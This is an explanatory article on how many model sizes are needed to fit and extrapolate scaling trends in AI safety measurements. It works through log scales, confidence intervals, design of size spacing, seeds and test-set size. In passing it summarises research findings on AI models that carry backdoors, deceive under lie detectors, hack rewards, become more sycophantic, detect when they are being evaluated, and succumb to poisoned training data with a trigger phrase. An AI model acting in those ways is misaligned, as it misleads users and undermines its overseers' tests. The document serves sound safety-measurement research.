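# How many model sizes are needed to fit and extrapolate a safety trend

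## What a trend across model sizes is and what can be claimed from one

A scaling trend is a regular change in some measured quantity as AI models get larger. Size means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model that are set during training; a 7B model has seven billion of them. Safety researchers look for these trends in behaviours they want to be rare, such as sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong, and in the tools meant to catch those behaviours. They usually test a handful of models from one family, which a developer built in different sizes to the same design and ideally trained on the same data with the same recipe. They then fit a line to the results and use it to describe how the behaviour changes with size, or to forecast it for a model that nobody has tested.

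The practice of extrapolating from small models to large ones comes from language model training, where a full-size run costs too much for developers to test many settings on it, so they test them on small models instead. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers that study such trends. Only 13 of them involved training any model larger than 2B parameters, and the field had not agreed on how far beyond the measured sizes a fit stays accurate. Safety researchers face the same cost problem and also have to plan ahead. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs of trouble, so that a team guarding a new model could know in advance how good its probe will be.

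Such studies rarely have more than ten sizes, because few families do. *Pythia* (2023) was built for this kind of comparison and offers ten sizes from 14M to 12B, all trained on the same data in the same order. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a stronger family, has seven, from 0.5B to 72B. Among the newer families that Wu and Wei used, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 supplied four sizes each, Ministral-3 three and OLMo-3 two. Some studies leave out larger sizes because of the computing power they require. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), which measured how easily attackers fool models of different sizes, stopped at 14B with Qwen2.5 for this reason. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) covers four Pythia sizes and gives a figure of 20 to 40 GPU-hours for every training run at 30B to 70B.

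### What the literature reports

In October 2026 Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, sorted published findings by the kind of risk and by whether the risk, or the effort to contain it, grows with size. Most of the comparisons use two to five sizes within one family. Some of the entries for six of Canale's seven categories:

| Risk | Worse in larger models | Better in larger models | Flat or mixed |
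|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | Attacks that fill the prompt with examples need fewer of them | Assistants trained on human feedback are harder to attack, 2.7B–52B | No link with size within families, 7B–70B |
| Poisoning (harmful examples planted in training data) | Larger models more susceptible, 1.5B–72B | None listed | Models fragile, no size trend reported |
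| Sycophancy | Larger models agree more with the user | Reliance on language shortcuts in picture questions falls, 7B–72B | Common across assistants |
| Truthfulness and calibration | Largest pretrained models least truthful | Stated confidence matches accuracy better | Accuracy rises, honesty does not |
| Deception and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) | Backdoors survive safety training best in the largest models | Undetected deception under a lie detector falls from 34% to 14%, 1B–405B | None listed |
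| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | More capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards | A 6.9B model over-optimises less than a 1B model | Weak dependence on the size of the trained model, two sizes |

Within the same model family, one unwanted behaviour can become more common with size while another becomes less common. Between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that read images, visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3% while language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%. Whether models get safer as they grow therefore depends on the behaviour and the test, and anyone who reports a trend has to name both.

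Some of the disagreement may also be noise, and the table does not show how much. The entry on assistants that are harder to attack is based on 2022 work by Ganguli and colleagues. Howe and colleagues point out that it rests on three model sizes, too few for a clear trend. Their own experiments covered more sizes and still gave mixed results. On a film-review task, their attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the 12B one. On spam detection, the 6.7B model was easier to attack than the 124M one, despite being more than fifty times larger.

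### How to read a fitted line

Researchers plot model size on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase, or decade, takes up the same width, so 1B to 10B is as long as 10B to 100B. On a linear axis that reached 72B, the sizes 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B would crowd together at the left edge. The span of a study is the number of decades between its smallest and largest models. Qwen2.5, which runs from 0.5B to 72B, spans about 2.2 decades.

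Each model contributes one point, and the usual fit is the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is the change in the measured quantity for each tenfold increase in model size. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of how well open models can tell a test from ordinary use, reports a slope of about 0.07 on AUROC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the same study, instruction tuning (the extra training that makes a raw model follow requests) added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family. A change of training recipe can therefore matter more than a hundredfold increase in size, which is why the models in a fit should share one family and one recipe.

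If the vertical axis is logarithmic as well, a straight line means that multiplying the size by a given factor multiplies the outcome by a fixed factor, whatever the starting size. This is a power law, E = A × N^b, where E is the outcome, N is the size, and the exponent b is the slope of the line. Wu and Wei found that the probe's error fell from 0.18 to 0.056 across the seven Qwen2.5 models, with an exponent of −0.22. Increasing the size tenfold therefore multiplies the error by 10^−0.22, or about 0.60, and doubling it multiplies the error by 0.86.

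Measured points fall above or below the line, and scatter is the standard deviation of those differences. When scatter is large, many different lines fit the points about equally well. Some scatter comes from the seed, the random starting point of a training run, because two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models. In one of Canale's experiments, a sharp rise at 72B appeared with one seed but not with two others.

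Two kinds of band can surround the line. A confidence interval gives a range for the line itself (or for its slope). Drawn along the whole line, it is narrow over the middle sizes and wide at the ends, because a small tilt moves the ends most. A prediction interval gives a range for one new model's result. It is always wider than the confidence interval because it includes the new model's own scatter as well as the uncertainty about the line. More data can shrink the confidence interval almost to nothing but can't remove that scatter from the prediction interval. The label "95%" means that if researchers repeated the whole study many times, the method would produce intervals containing the value being estimated or predicted about 95% of the time.

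### An invented example, and the scale to fit it on

In this invented example, a developer has five models from one family, each about 3.2 times the size of the next smallest, and records how often each misbehaves on the same set of prompts.

| Size | 0.1B | 0.32B | 1B | 3.2B | 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour rate | 10% | 14% | 13% | 21% | 20% |
| Logit of the rate | −2.20 | −1.82 | −1.90 | −1.32 | −1.39 |

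The logit of a rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. The smallest model's rate of 10% has a logit of ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.20. A rate of 50% has a logit of zero, and lower rates have negative logits.

The line is fitted to logits because a straight line is unbounded, while a rate must stay between 0 and 100%. *The arcsine is asinine* (Warton and Hui, 2011), a paper on proportions in ecology, gives an example in which a line through raw percentages predicts that leaves lose −1.3% of their area. Logits run from minus to plus infinity, and every one of them converts back into a possible rate. The slope is also easy to interpret, because adding a fixed amount to the logit multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Going from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25, and so does going from 80% to 90%.

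For counts such as "20 out of 100", Warton and Hui prefer logistic regression. It assumes the same straight line in logits but fits the counts directly, and they add a random term if the results vary more than sampling alone would explain. Fitting an ordinary line to the five logits is cruder, but a reader can check it by hand.

Rates of exactly 0 or 100% are hard to use in a fit because their logits are infinite. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), which fits a line to the logits of attack success rates, replaces a zero from N trials with 1/(2N). This keeps the fit finite, but makes the point's position depend on the number of trials. No successes in 100 trials gives a logit of −5.3, while none in 1,000 gives −7.6, so a trend that depends heavily on such a point is suspect.

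Quantities with no natural ceiling, such as a language model's prediction error or the number of training examples needed to remove a bad habit, need a different scale. They cannot fall below zero, and ratios describe their changes better than differences do, so researchers fit their plain logarithm, which makes a power law straight. The choice of scale can change the apparent shape of a trend. Wu and Wei plotted the same seven models both ways. The AUROC points bend towards the ceiling of 1 and appear to level off, while the remaining error, 1 − AUROC, follows a straight line on log axes.

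### Four claims, from easier to harder

The most modest claim is that two sizes differ, for example, that the 10B model misbehaves more often than the 0.1B model. This claim requires enough prompts and seeds at both sizes, but no fitted line. Such a difference is little evidence about the effect of size, because any other difference between the two models could be the cause. The scatter around a trend can't be estimated either, since a line always passes exactly through two points. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares smaller with larger models in two families, finds differences in opposite directions, and concludes that "scale does not have a fixed safety direction". With one pair per family, the data can support little more than that conclusion.

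Claiming a direction over the measured range also requires that the behaviour tends to rise (or fall) across all the sizes by more than scatter would produce. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test suite for harmful actions by AI agents, found misbehaviour rates of 18.5%, 14.3% and 12.5% in three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest, and took this as a sign that safety scales with size. The same order appeared in a second test condition, which gives the claim some support. However, three results with no underlying trend will rise or fall steadily one time in three by chance.

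Adding models from different families does not show that a trend holds within each family. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, pooled 15 models from four families and concluded that the internal ability to tell a test from real use grows as a power law of size. They left out the Qwen family, whose pattern they considered anomalous. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, applied a similar probe to the same benchmark with more sizes per family. Across six Qwen2.5 models, the AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5B to 0.792 at 3B, dropped to 0.690 at 7B and was 0.730 at 32B. Across three Gemma 2 models, it fell from 0.756 to 0.586. The two studies mostly cover different families, so Manek's results do not refute the pooled fit for the models it includes,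 but they are a good reason not to expect the same rise within any particular family.

Showing that a trend is flat is harder than showing that it rises or falls. A small, noisy study will often find no clear slope whatever the truth is, so researchers who claim flatness have to show that any slope is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters with three seeds for each configuration, 72 models in all. They planted documents that teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents and worked with 250 at all four sizes, so the number needed lies between 100 and 250 at each size. If that number follows a power law, its exponent is between about −0.3 and 0.3, because the number changes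 by a factor of at most 2.5 while model size grows by a factor of about 22. This rules out the assumption the paper challenged, that the number grows in proportion to model size (an exponent of 1), but a gentle slope is still possible.

A claim about the value at an unmeasured size is the hardest to support. It needs everything that a claim about direction needs, and the trend must also keep its shape where there are no data. Chaudhary and colleagues present their power law as a way to forecast larger models. Wu and Wei tested their trend by fitting it to three or more of the smallest models in a family and predicting the next one up. Their predictions came within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases. That is encouraging, but the next model up in Qwen2.5 is only two to three times larger, while a forecast from 10B to 100B spans a factor of ten.

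The five invented rates double from the smallest model to the largest, but they fall in two of the four steps between neighbouring sizes. A developer might want to report that misbehaviour grows with size, a sceptic might call the same points flat with some noise, and a policymaker will ask about the rate at 100B. Which reading the data favour depends on the interval around the slope, and the width of that interval depends on how many sizes the developer measured and how far apart they are.

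## Choosing how many sizes to measure and how far apart

The interval around a slope also depends on how far the results scatter about the line, and more seeds and test questions can reduce that scatter, up to a point. A team largely fixes the number and spread of sizes when it picks a model family, so it helps to know beforehand how they affect precision.

### The width of the interval

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of a model's size, so that one unit of x is one decade, and let y be the model's result on the chosen scale, which for a misbehaviour rate is the logit. The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the results:

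slope = Σ (x − x̄) y / Sxx, with Sxx = Σ (x − x̄)²

Here x̄ is the average of the x values, and Sxx measures how widely the sizes spread around it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out in an appendix on designing such studies that each result affects the slope in proportion to its distance from x̄. An error at the smallest or largest size therefore tilts the line most, while an error at x̄ does not tilt it.

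Suppose that each result misses the true line by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and that the misses at different sizes are independent. The variance of the slope is then σ² Σ (x − x̄)² / Sxx², which simplifies to σ² / Sxx, and its standard error is σ / √Sxx. Nobody knows σ, so researchers put in its place the scatter s of their own points. They add up the squared distances from the fitted line, divide by m − 2 (where m is the number of sizes) and take the square root. The divisor is m − 2 because a line can always pass exactly through two points, which leaves only m − 2 independent pieces of information about the noise. Statisticians call these the degrees of freedom. Since s is only an estimate, the interval needs an extra allowance, which comes from Student's t distribution:

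95% half-width = t(m − 2) × s / √Sxx

With many degrees of freedom t is close to 1.96. With one it is 12.7.

If the m sizes are evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis over a span of R decades, neighbours lie R / (m − 1) apart and the sum of squares has a simple form:

Sxx = R² m(m + 1) / (12(m − 1))

For five sizes over two decades, Sxx is 4 × 5 × 6 / (12 × 4) = 2.5. Its square root is 1.58 and t(3) is 3.18, so the half-width is 3.18 / 1.58, or 2.0 times the scatter. The same calculation for other numbers of sizes over two decades gives:

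| Sizes | t | √Sxx | Half-width, in units of scatter per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.71 | 1.41 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 4.30 | 1.49 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 3.18 | 1.58 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 2.57 | 1.76 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2.45 | 1.85 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 2.02 | 1.1 |

Going from three sizes to five cuts the half-width by seven units of scatter, and going from five to ten cuts it by less than one more. Nearly all of the early gain comes from a smaller t, since √Sxx barely grows. With three sizes, the estimate of the scatter has only one degree of freedom. If the noise is normal, the 95% range for that estimate runs from 0.03 to 2.2 times the true value. Three points sometimes line up by luck, and t has to be large enough to cover those cases. With five sizes the range narrows to between 0.27 and 1.8 times the true value, so t can be much smaller. Beyond about ten sizes, the half-width shrinks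 roughly with the square root of the number of sizes, so halving it from its value at ten would take about forty sizes, more than any public family has.

Doubling the span halves the interval for any number of sizes, because √Sxx is proportional to R. The same vertical noise tilts a long line less than a short one. Five sizes over four decades give a half-width of 1.0, slightly better than ten sizes over two decades. Hoel (1958), in *Efficiency Problems in Polynomial Estimation*, calculated the gain from doubling the number of evenly spaced points within a fixed range, and from doubling both the number and the range. Doubling both here, to ten sizes over four decades, would reduce the half-width to 0.6.

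Doubling the span in decades means squaring the ratio between the largest and smallest models, which takes much more compute if the range is extended upwards. If the training data grow in step with the model, the compute for one training run grows with the square of the model's size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run at 1B parameters then takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134M, or 65,536 runs at 4M. Extending the range downwards takes very little compute, but it helps only if the small models are capable of the behaviour at all. A wider range also leaves more room for the trend to bend, and the formula assumes a straight trend.

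A team can use the formula in reverse to find how precise each measurement has to be. Suppose it expects a slope of about 0.4 logits per decade at rates near 15%, and wants a half-width no larger than the slope itself. With five sizes over two decades, the scatter can be up to 0.2 logits, or between two and three percentage points. With three sizes, it can be only 0.04 logits, about half a percentage point. At these limits, the interval would still exclude zero only about half the time, because the estimated slope is as likely to fall below the true slope as above it. Canale does the corresponding calculation for the exponent of a power law. To know the exponent to within 0.1, a study with five sizes over two decades must measure the outcome at each size to within about 11%. With seven sizes, it must measure to within 16%.

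### Five sizes and three in the invented example

The hypothetical developer measured five sizes from 0.1B to 10B, evenly spaced on a log scale, so √Sxx is 1.58. The least-squares line through the five logits rises by 0.42 per decade and passes through −1.72 at 1B. From the smallest model to the largest, the residuals are −0.05, 0.12, −0.18, 0.19 and −0.08. Their squares sum to 0.091. Dividing by three degrees of freedom and taking the square root gives a scatter of 0.174 logits. The standard error of the slope is 0.174 / 1.58 = 0.11, and multiplying by 3.18 gives a half-width of 0.35.

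The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.07 to 0.77 logits per decade. It excludes zero, so the data support a rise over the measured range, but only barely. The steepness of the rise is still very uncertain, since a tenfold increase in size could multiply the odds of misbehaviour by anything from 1.07 to about 2.2.

If the developer had tested only the first, third and fifth models, the middle one would have no weight in the slope, because the three sizes are evenly spaced. The slope would be the difference between the two end logits divided by the span, (−1.39 + 2.20) / 2, or 0.41. The residuals would be only 0.04, −0.07 and 0.04, and the scatter would be 0.089, about half its earlier value. But the multiplier would rise from 2.0 to 9.0, making the half-width 0.80. The interval would run from −0.40 to 1.21, which includes a steep rise, no change and a steep fall.

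| Models tested | Slope | 95% interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.42 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.83 |
| First, third and fifth | 0.41 | −0.40 to 1.21 | 0.98 |
| The three smallest | 0.30 | −3.1 to 3.7 | 0.55 |

R² is the share of the variation in the results that the line accounts for, and papers often quote it as a sign of a good fit. The three-size plot looks straighter and has the higher R², at 0.98, but only the five-size plot is enough to establish the direction of the trend. A line can usually pass closer to three points than to five, and with two points R² is always exactly 1. A high R² from three sizes is therefore weak evidence, and a paper that reports one should also give the interval.

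The three smallest models span one decade of size instead of two, which makes the interval on their slope too wide to be useful. A developer who tested these models first and stopped there would have learned almost nothing about the slope.

### Where to put the sizes

Putting half of the measurements at the smallest size and half at the largest gives the most precise slope and the narrowest interval, because the results at the two ends count most. This raises Sxx to mR² / 4. Even spacing on the logarithmic axis is more common but gives a less precise slope. *Spacing of Information in Polynomial Regression* (de la Garza, 1954) proved more generally that, for a polynomial of degree d, any arrangement of measurements over more than d + 1 positions has an equally precise counterpart that uses only d + 1, so two positions are enough for a straight line.

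With six measurements over two decades, the choice makes this much difference to a fitted straight line:

| Placement | Half-width, in units of scatter per decade |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 1.7 |
| Two at the bottom, two in the middle, two at the top | 1.4 |
| Three at each end | 1.1 |

The saving depends on knowing beforehand that the trend is straight. If a behaviour rises up to 1B and then falls back, measurements at 0.1B and 10B alone will show a flat line with a narrow interval, and the researchers won't be able to tell from the data that they missed the rise. For a trend that might follow a simple curve, the standard advice is to keep some measurements in between. The reference note *Optimal Designs for Polynomial Regression in One Variable* gives the placements that minimize the joint uncertainty of the fitted coefficients. For a quadratic curve, they are the two ends and the middle,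 with a third of the measurements at each. For a cubic, they are the two ends and two inner points, at about 0.36B and 2.8B on a range from 0.1B to 10B. Guest (1958), in *The Spacing of Observations in Polynomial Regression*, minimized the largest variance of the fitted curve within the range and arrived at the same points.

Forecasting a larger model needs another arrangement. Hoel and Levine solved this problem for polynomials in 1964, and *On a Theorem of Hoel and Levine on Extrapolation Designs* (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1965) extended the solution to other kinds of curve. The best positions are the Chebyshev points, which always include both ends of the range and cluster towards them when there are many. The number of measurements at each position should be proportional to how strongly an error there would move the forecast. If the invented developer wanted to forecast 100B from a straight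 line, three quarters of the measurements would go to the 10B model and one quarter to the 0.1B model. If the trend might be quadratic, one seventh would go to the 0.1B model and three sevenths each to the 1B and 10B models. The larger models get most of the measurements because they are closest to the target.

These classical designs assume that an experimenter can take any number of independent measurements at any position, but a model family usually has one model at each size. Training the 10B model again with new seeds helps, but every repeat shares whatever is peculiar to that size, such as an unusual ratio of depth to width, so six runs at two sizes are less informative than the formula implies. The classical theory also assumes that the shape of the trend is known, but safety researchers are often trying to find that shape. Spacing the sizes evenly on a log scale is therefore a sensible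 default. With five sizes, this increases the standard error of the extrapolation fairly little, to 2.0 units of scatter from 1.6 for a design with two models near each end and one in the middle.

A team that works with released models has to decide which ones to skip. If it can measure only four of the seven Qwen2.5 models, the four smallest, from 0.5B to 7B, give a half-width of 5.1 units of scatter. Choosing 0.5B, 3B, 14B and 72B instead gives 2.7. The second choice uses far more computing power, but it is nearly twice as precise.

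### When three sizes can be enough

Three sizes give such wide intervals in the table because researchers have to estimate the noise from the same three points they use to fit the line. If they know the noise from another source, they can replace the multiplier 12.7 with 1.96, and the half-width for three sizes over two decades drops from 9.0 to 1.4 units of scatter. In the invented example, a developer who already knew that results scatter by 0.174 logits could report a slope of 0.41, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.65, from three models.

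Lourie and colleagues think researchers learn far more from a few well-separated model sizes than from many nearby ones, so they used three sizes in their experiment. They tested whether a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, trains better with its normalization layers before or after each processing step. These layers keep the numbers inside the network within a steady range. The team fitted a trend to models of 4M and 34M parameters and checked it against models of 134M.

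The design relied on many runs at each size. For the older arrangement, with the layers after each step, they trained 511 models at 4M, 512 at 34M and 128 at 134M, each with its own randomly drawn training settings. For the newer one they trained 128 at each size. The total was more than 1,500 runs, but at these sizes they used only as much compute as a handful of 1B runs. With so many runs, they could closely estimate the best achievable result at each size. They also had good reason to trust the shape of the trend, since their other experiments had followed it from 4M to 268M. They left the third size out of the fit and used it to test the trend. The newer arrangement passed easily, and the older one did less well.

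Most safety studies meet none of these conditions. They typically have one released model per size and no established law for the behaviour, and they fit the trend to all three sizes, which leaves none to test it. Repeated runs would show how much results vary between runs, but not the scatter specific to each size. Three sizes can still support a claim about a slope when the effect across the range is many times larger than any plausible error at a single size. For a small effect, adding a fourth and fifth size usually helps more than measuring the first three more closely.

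### Evidence from fitted trends

The table assumes a straight line and well-behaved noise. Most evidence on how many models people need in practice comes from studies of training loss, a language model's average error in predicting text. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected results for 485 published models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. For each family, they set aside the largest models, fitted a five-parameter formula in model size and training tokens to smaller ones, and recorded the prediction error as a percentage of the true loss.

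They advise that "5 models is a safe bet" and that more models make the result more robust. Adding models tended to reduce the error, even when the added models were small. Using models closer in size to the target also helped, but less consistently. In the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough to predict the largest to within 10%. In Pythia, the smallest models had no predictive value, while the others predicted about equally well, even for a target 34 times larger.

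The error did not fall steadily in any family. One unusual model, such as the 2.8B version of Pythia, could spoil a fit, and adding larger models did not always repair it. Cross-validation, which means refitting without each model in turn, failed to identify the model responsible. Because adding more models reduced the effect of a single bad one, Choshen and colleagues recommend spending a budget on additional sizes rather than on repeated seeds of the same size. They could not say whether to space the sizes evenly, logarithmically or in some other way, and left that question for later work.

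The agreement between their five models and the five in the table is partly a coincidence. Choshen and colleagues used many checkpoints, or saved states, from each training run, which gave them far more than five data points and improved the fits considerably. Training loss also has unusually little noise. Runs that differ only in their seed vary by up to about 4%, and the fits' prediction errors were usually no lower than 4%. Anyone measuring a noisier behaviour, with one result per model, should treat five as a minimum.

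They also tried to do without most of the sizes by taking the effect of size from other families and fitting only the rest of the formula to the new one. For OLMo, this predicted the loss of a 7B model from 1B checkpoints to within 1%. For OPT, the prediction for the 175B model was off by 37% when starting from 8.7B and by 15% when starting from 30B. This shortcut is even riskier for safety behaviours because the direction of their trend with size can differ between families, as Manek found for evaluation awareness.

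A case closer to safety comes from Canale, who reanalysed data released by Howe and colleagues. Howe's team had turned Pythia models of eight sizes into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, then trained them to resist attacks on their inputs. Canale examined how much computing power this training needed to hold the attack's success rate to 10% or less, and how that amount grew with model size. The classifiers had between 7.6M and 2.6B parameters, a span of 2.5 decades, with two seeds at each size.

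| Sizes in the fit (spam task) | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| The four smallest | 0.25 | −0.37 to 0.87 |

The fit to all eight sizes shows that the cost of the defence grows with model size, but less than proportionally. Leaving out any one size keeps the exponent between 0.55 and 0.66. The fit to only the four smallest sizes is consistent with anything from a falling cost to one that grows almost in proportion to size. That range includes the eight-size estimate of 0.60, so the two fits do not contradict each other.

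Two things changed besides the number of sizes, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of that number. First, the four smallest models cover little more than one decade. Having half the runs and about half the span would by itself widen an interval roughly threefold, which accounts for most of the difference. Second, the four smallest models all went through the same number of training rounds, but across all eight models the number fell from 60 for the smallest to 5 for the largest, to keep training compute similar. Canale suspects that this inflated the cost for small models and made the exponent from all eight too low. The trend may also steepen with size, which would make the slope lower at the small end, but the evidence for this was not statistically significant.

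The scatter in these data was 0.59 in the natural logarithm of the cost, so a typical run lay off the line by a factor of about 1.8. By Canale's planning figures, the scatter can be no more than 0.19 if eight sizes over 2.2 decades are to give the exponent to within 0.1. Eight sizes were not enough without repeats. The two seeds, fitted separately, gave estimates of 0.65 and 0.55, and neither interval was narrow enough to pass the test Canale had registered in advance.

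### Letting an algorithm choose the runs

Teams that train their own models can choose each run based on the results of earlier ones. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called SL². After every run, it refits the scaling law from many starting points and keeps all the versions that fit the data reasonably well. It then estimates how much each remaining run would reduce uncertainty about the large models of interest, weighs that against the run's cost, and picks the run with the best score. A run's value comes partly from making each version more precise and partly from distinguishing between versions that make similar predictions for small models but different ones for large models.

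Li and colleagues tested SL² on 65 scaling laws from eight kinds of training problem. They scored its predictions with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average. SL² had a tenth of the full computing budget on six of the eight kinds and half on the other two. Its average score was 0.79. Fitting only the half of the available runs that used the least compute gave 0.32, and fitting only the half that used the most gave 0.61. Fitting every available run gave about 0.71, even though SL² used far fewer runs. Adding runs can worsen predictions when the formula is slightly wrong, because small models that follow a somewhat different trend pull the fit away from the large ones.

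The finding about low-compute runs matters for anyone planning to train many small models, but SL² needs far more candidate runs than most safety researchers have. The pools in these tests held between 36 and 2,702 possible runs. SL² starts with the runs that need the least compute, two and a half for every parameter in the formula, before its selection procedure begins. A straight line has two parameters, so it requires five starting runs, which would use up most or all of a typical model family. SL² can also fail when behaviour changes abruptly at a size beyond the pilot runs, which is a serious weakness for anticipating new risks.

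*Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to save computing power, which is to start training many models of different sizes and repeatedly stop the least promising ones. This reduced the computing power needed to estimate a law for training loss by up to 98.7%. The method is of little use to a team that studies finished models, because there are no training runs to stop.

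### Which families offer enough sizes

Canale recommends at least five sizes spanning two orders of magnitude, all trained on the same data with the same recipe. Few public model families met that standard in late 2026. The table below lists the main candidates and applies the slope formula to their sizes. The Qwen3 and Gemma entries follow the model list in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, and the OLMo 2 sizes come from *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to different varieties of a language. Cerebras-GPT is an older family that Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*.

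| Family | Sizes | Range | Span in decades | Half-width, in units of scatter per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 10 | 14M–12B | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.5B–72B | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 7 | 111M–13B | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 0.6B–32B | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| OLMo 2 | 4 | 1B–32B | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 1B–27B | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 8B–405B | 1.7 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 3 | 2B–27B | 1.1 | 15.8 |

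Pythia has by far the best figures, but it dates from 2023 and its smallest models can do very little. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which models learn skills, left out every Pythia model below 410M because of poor performance. That leaves six sizes over 1.5 decades and nearly triples the half-width, from 0.8 to 2.3. The cut-off depends on the task. In Canale's reanalysis, the 14M model was good enough to classify spam but failed the competence check on two other tasks. Canale also notes that a raw 70M model cannot be sycophantic in any meaningful sense. Researchers should therefore count only the sizes that can perform the task, and set the cut-off before they see the trend.

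Limited computing power can also rule out the largest models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* includes 27B and 32B models in its main experiments only where computing power allowed. For Qwen3, dropping the 32B model leaves five sizes over 1.4 decades and widens the interval from 2.0 to 2.9 units of scatter. Including that model narrows the interval almost as much as going from four sizes to five does in the first table, because it increases the span as well as the number of sizes.

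Newer families don't always fit on a single size axis. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) lists four Qwen3.5 models, at 0.8B, 9B, 27B and 35B. The 35B model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters, about 3B, for each word. The total and active parameter counts differ by more than a factor of ten, so the choice of which to plot could greatly change the slope. The safest course is to leave such models out of the fit. Different release dates within a family can also be a sign that the training recipe changed. The OLMo 2 checkpoints are dated November 2024, March 2025 and April 2025, so anyone who uses all four sizes should check that the recipe stayed the same.

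Families also differ in how much text each model saw. Every Pythia model trained on the same 300 billion tokens (pieces of text), so its slope describes the effect of size alone. Cerebras-GPT used 20 tokens per parameter, so its larger models also saw more text and its slope combines the two effects. Kricheli and colleagues proved for several common formulas that when data and size rise in a fixed ratio, it becomes very hard to separate their contributions to the loss. In their experiments with about 1,900 models of 5M to 77M parameters, designs that allowed more variation in the ratio predicted unseen models better in 97.3% of comparisons. Measuring more sizes at the same ratio makes the combined slope more precise but does little to separate the two effects, so a forecast from such a family is safest for a larger model trained with the same ratio.

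## Measuring each size: seeds, test questions and tuning

All the half-widths so far are multiples of the scatter, which a team can reduce before fitting any line. It can train each model more than once, use more test questions, or tune the training more carefully. Each method reduces only one kind of error, so it helps to know which kind is largest before choosing among them.

### What goes into one point

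Take a single point on the plot, the logit of the misbehaviour rate at one size. It can miss the trend line because something is peculiar to that size, such as a mistake in the training code. This size-level deviation stays the same however often the team retrains the model. The point can also miss because of the seed, or because of the questions, since another sample of prompts would have given a different rate. If the team trains k models at that size, asks them all the same questions and averages the results, the variance of the point around the line is

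variance = σ²(size) + σ²(seed) / k + σ²(questions)

Only the seed term shrinks as k grows. Suppose the three standard deviations are 0.10 logits for the size, 0.20 for the seed and 0.10 for the questions. One seed gives a total of √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01), or 0.245 logits, and more seeds bring it down like this:

| Seeds per size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the point | 0.245 | 0.200 | 0.183 | 0.167 | 0.155 | 0.141 |

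Going from one seed to three removes a quarter of the error. Adding seven more removes only another 15%, and the error never falls below 0.141, however many seeds are used.

A team can calculate the question term in advance. A rate p measured on n independent questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n), which on the logit scale becomes 1 / √(n p (1 − p)). At a rate of 15%, about 780 questions reduce the logit standard error to 0.10. At a rate of 1%, the same precision takes about 10,000 questions, so rare behaviours need far larger test sets.

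The size term is the hardest to see, and it can be large. Choshen and colleagues mention an extreme case in which Pythia's developers fixed some inconsistencies in their code, leaving two versions of the 6.9B model whose losses differ by 40%. Ten more seeds run with the old code would all have had the same fault.

In the invented example, the five logits scatter around their line by 0.174. If the developer used 800 prompts, the questions account for roughly 0.10 of that, and the seed and size together account for about 0.14 (the parts add as squares). With one run per size, the developer can't separate the seed term from the size term. With several runs per size, the spread among runs of the same size estimates the seed term, and subtracting the seed and question variances from the total variance estimates the size term. The size estimate is crude because five sizes leave only three degrees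 of freedom. The subtraction sometimes gives a negative variance, which means only that the study is too small to measure the size term.

### More sizes or more seeds

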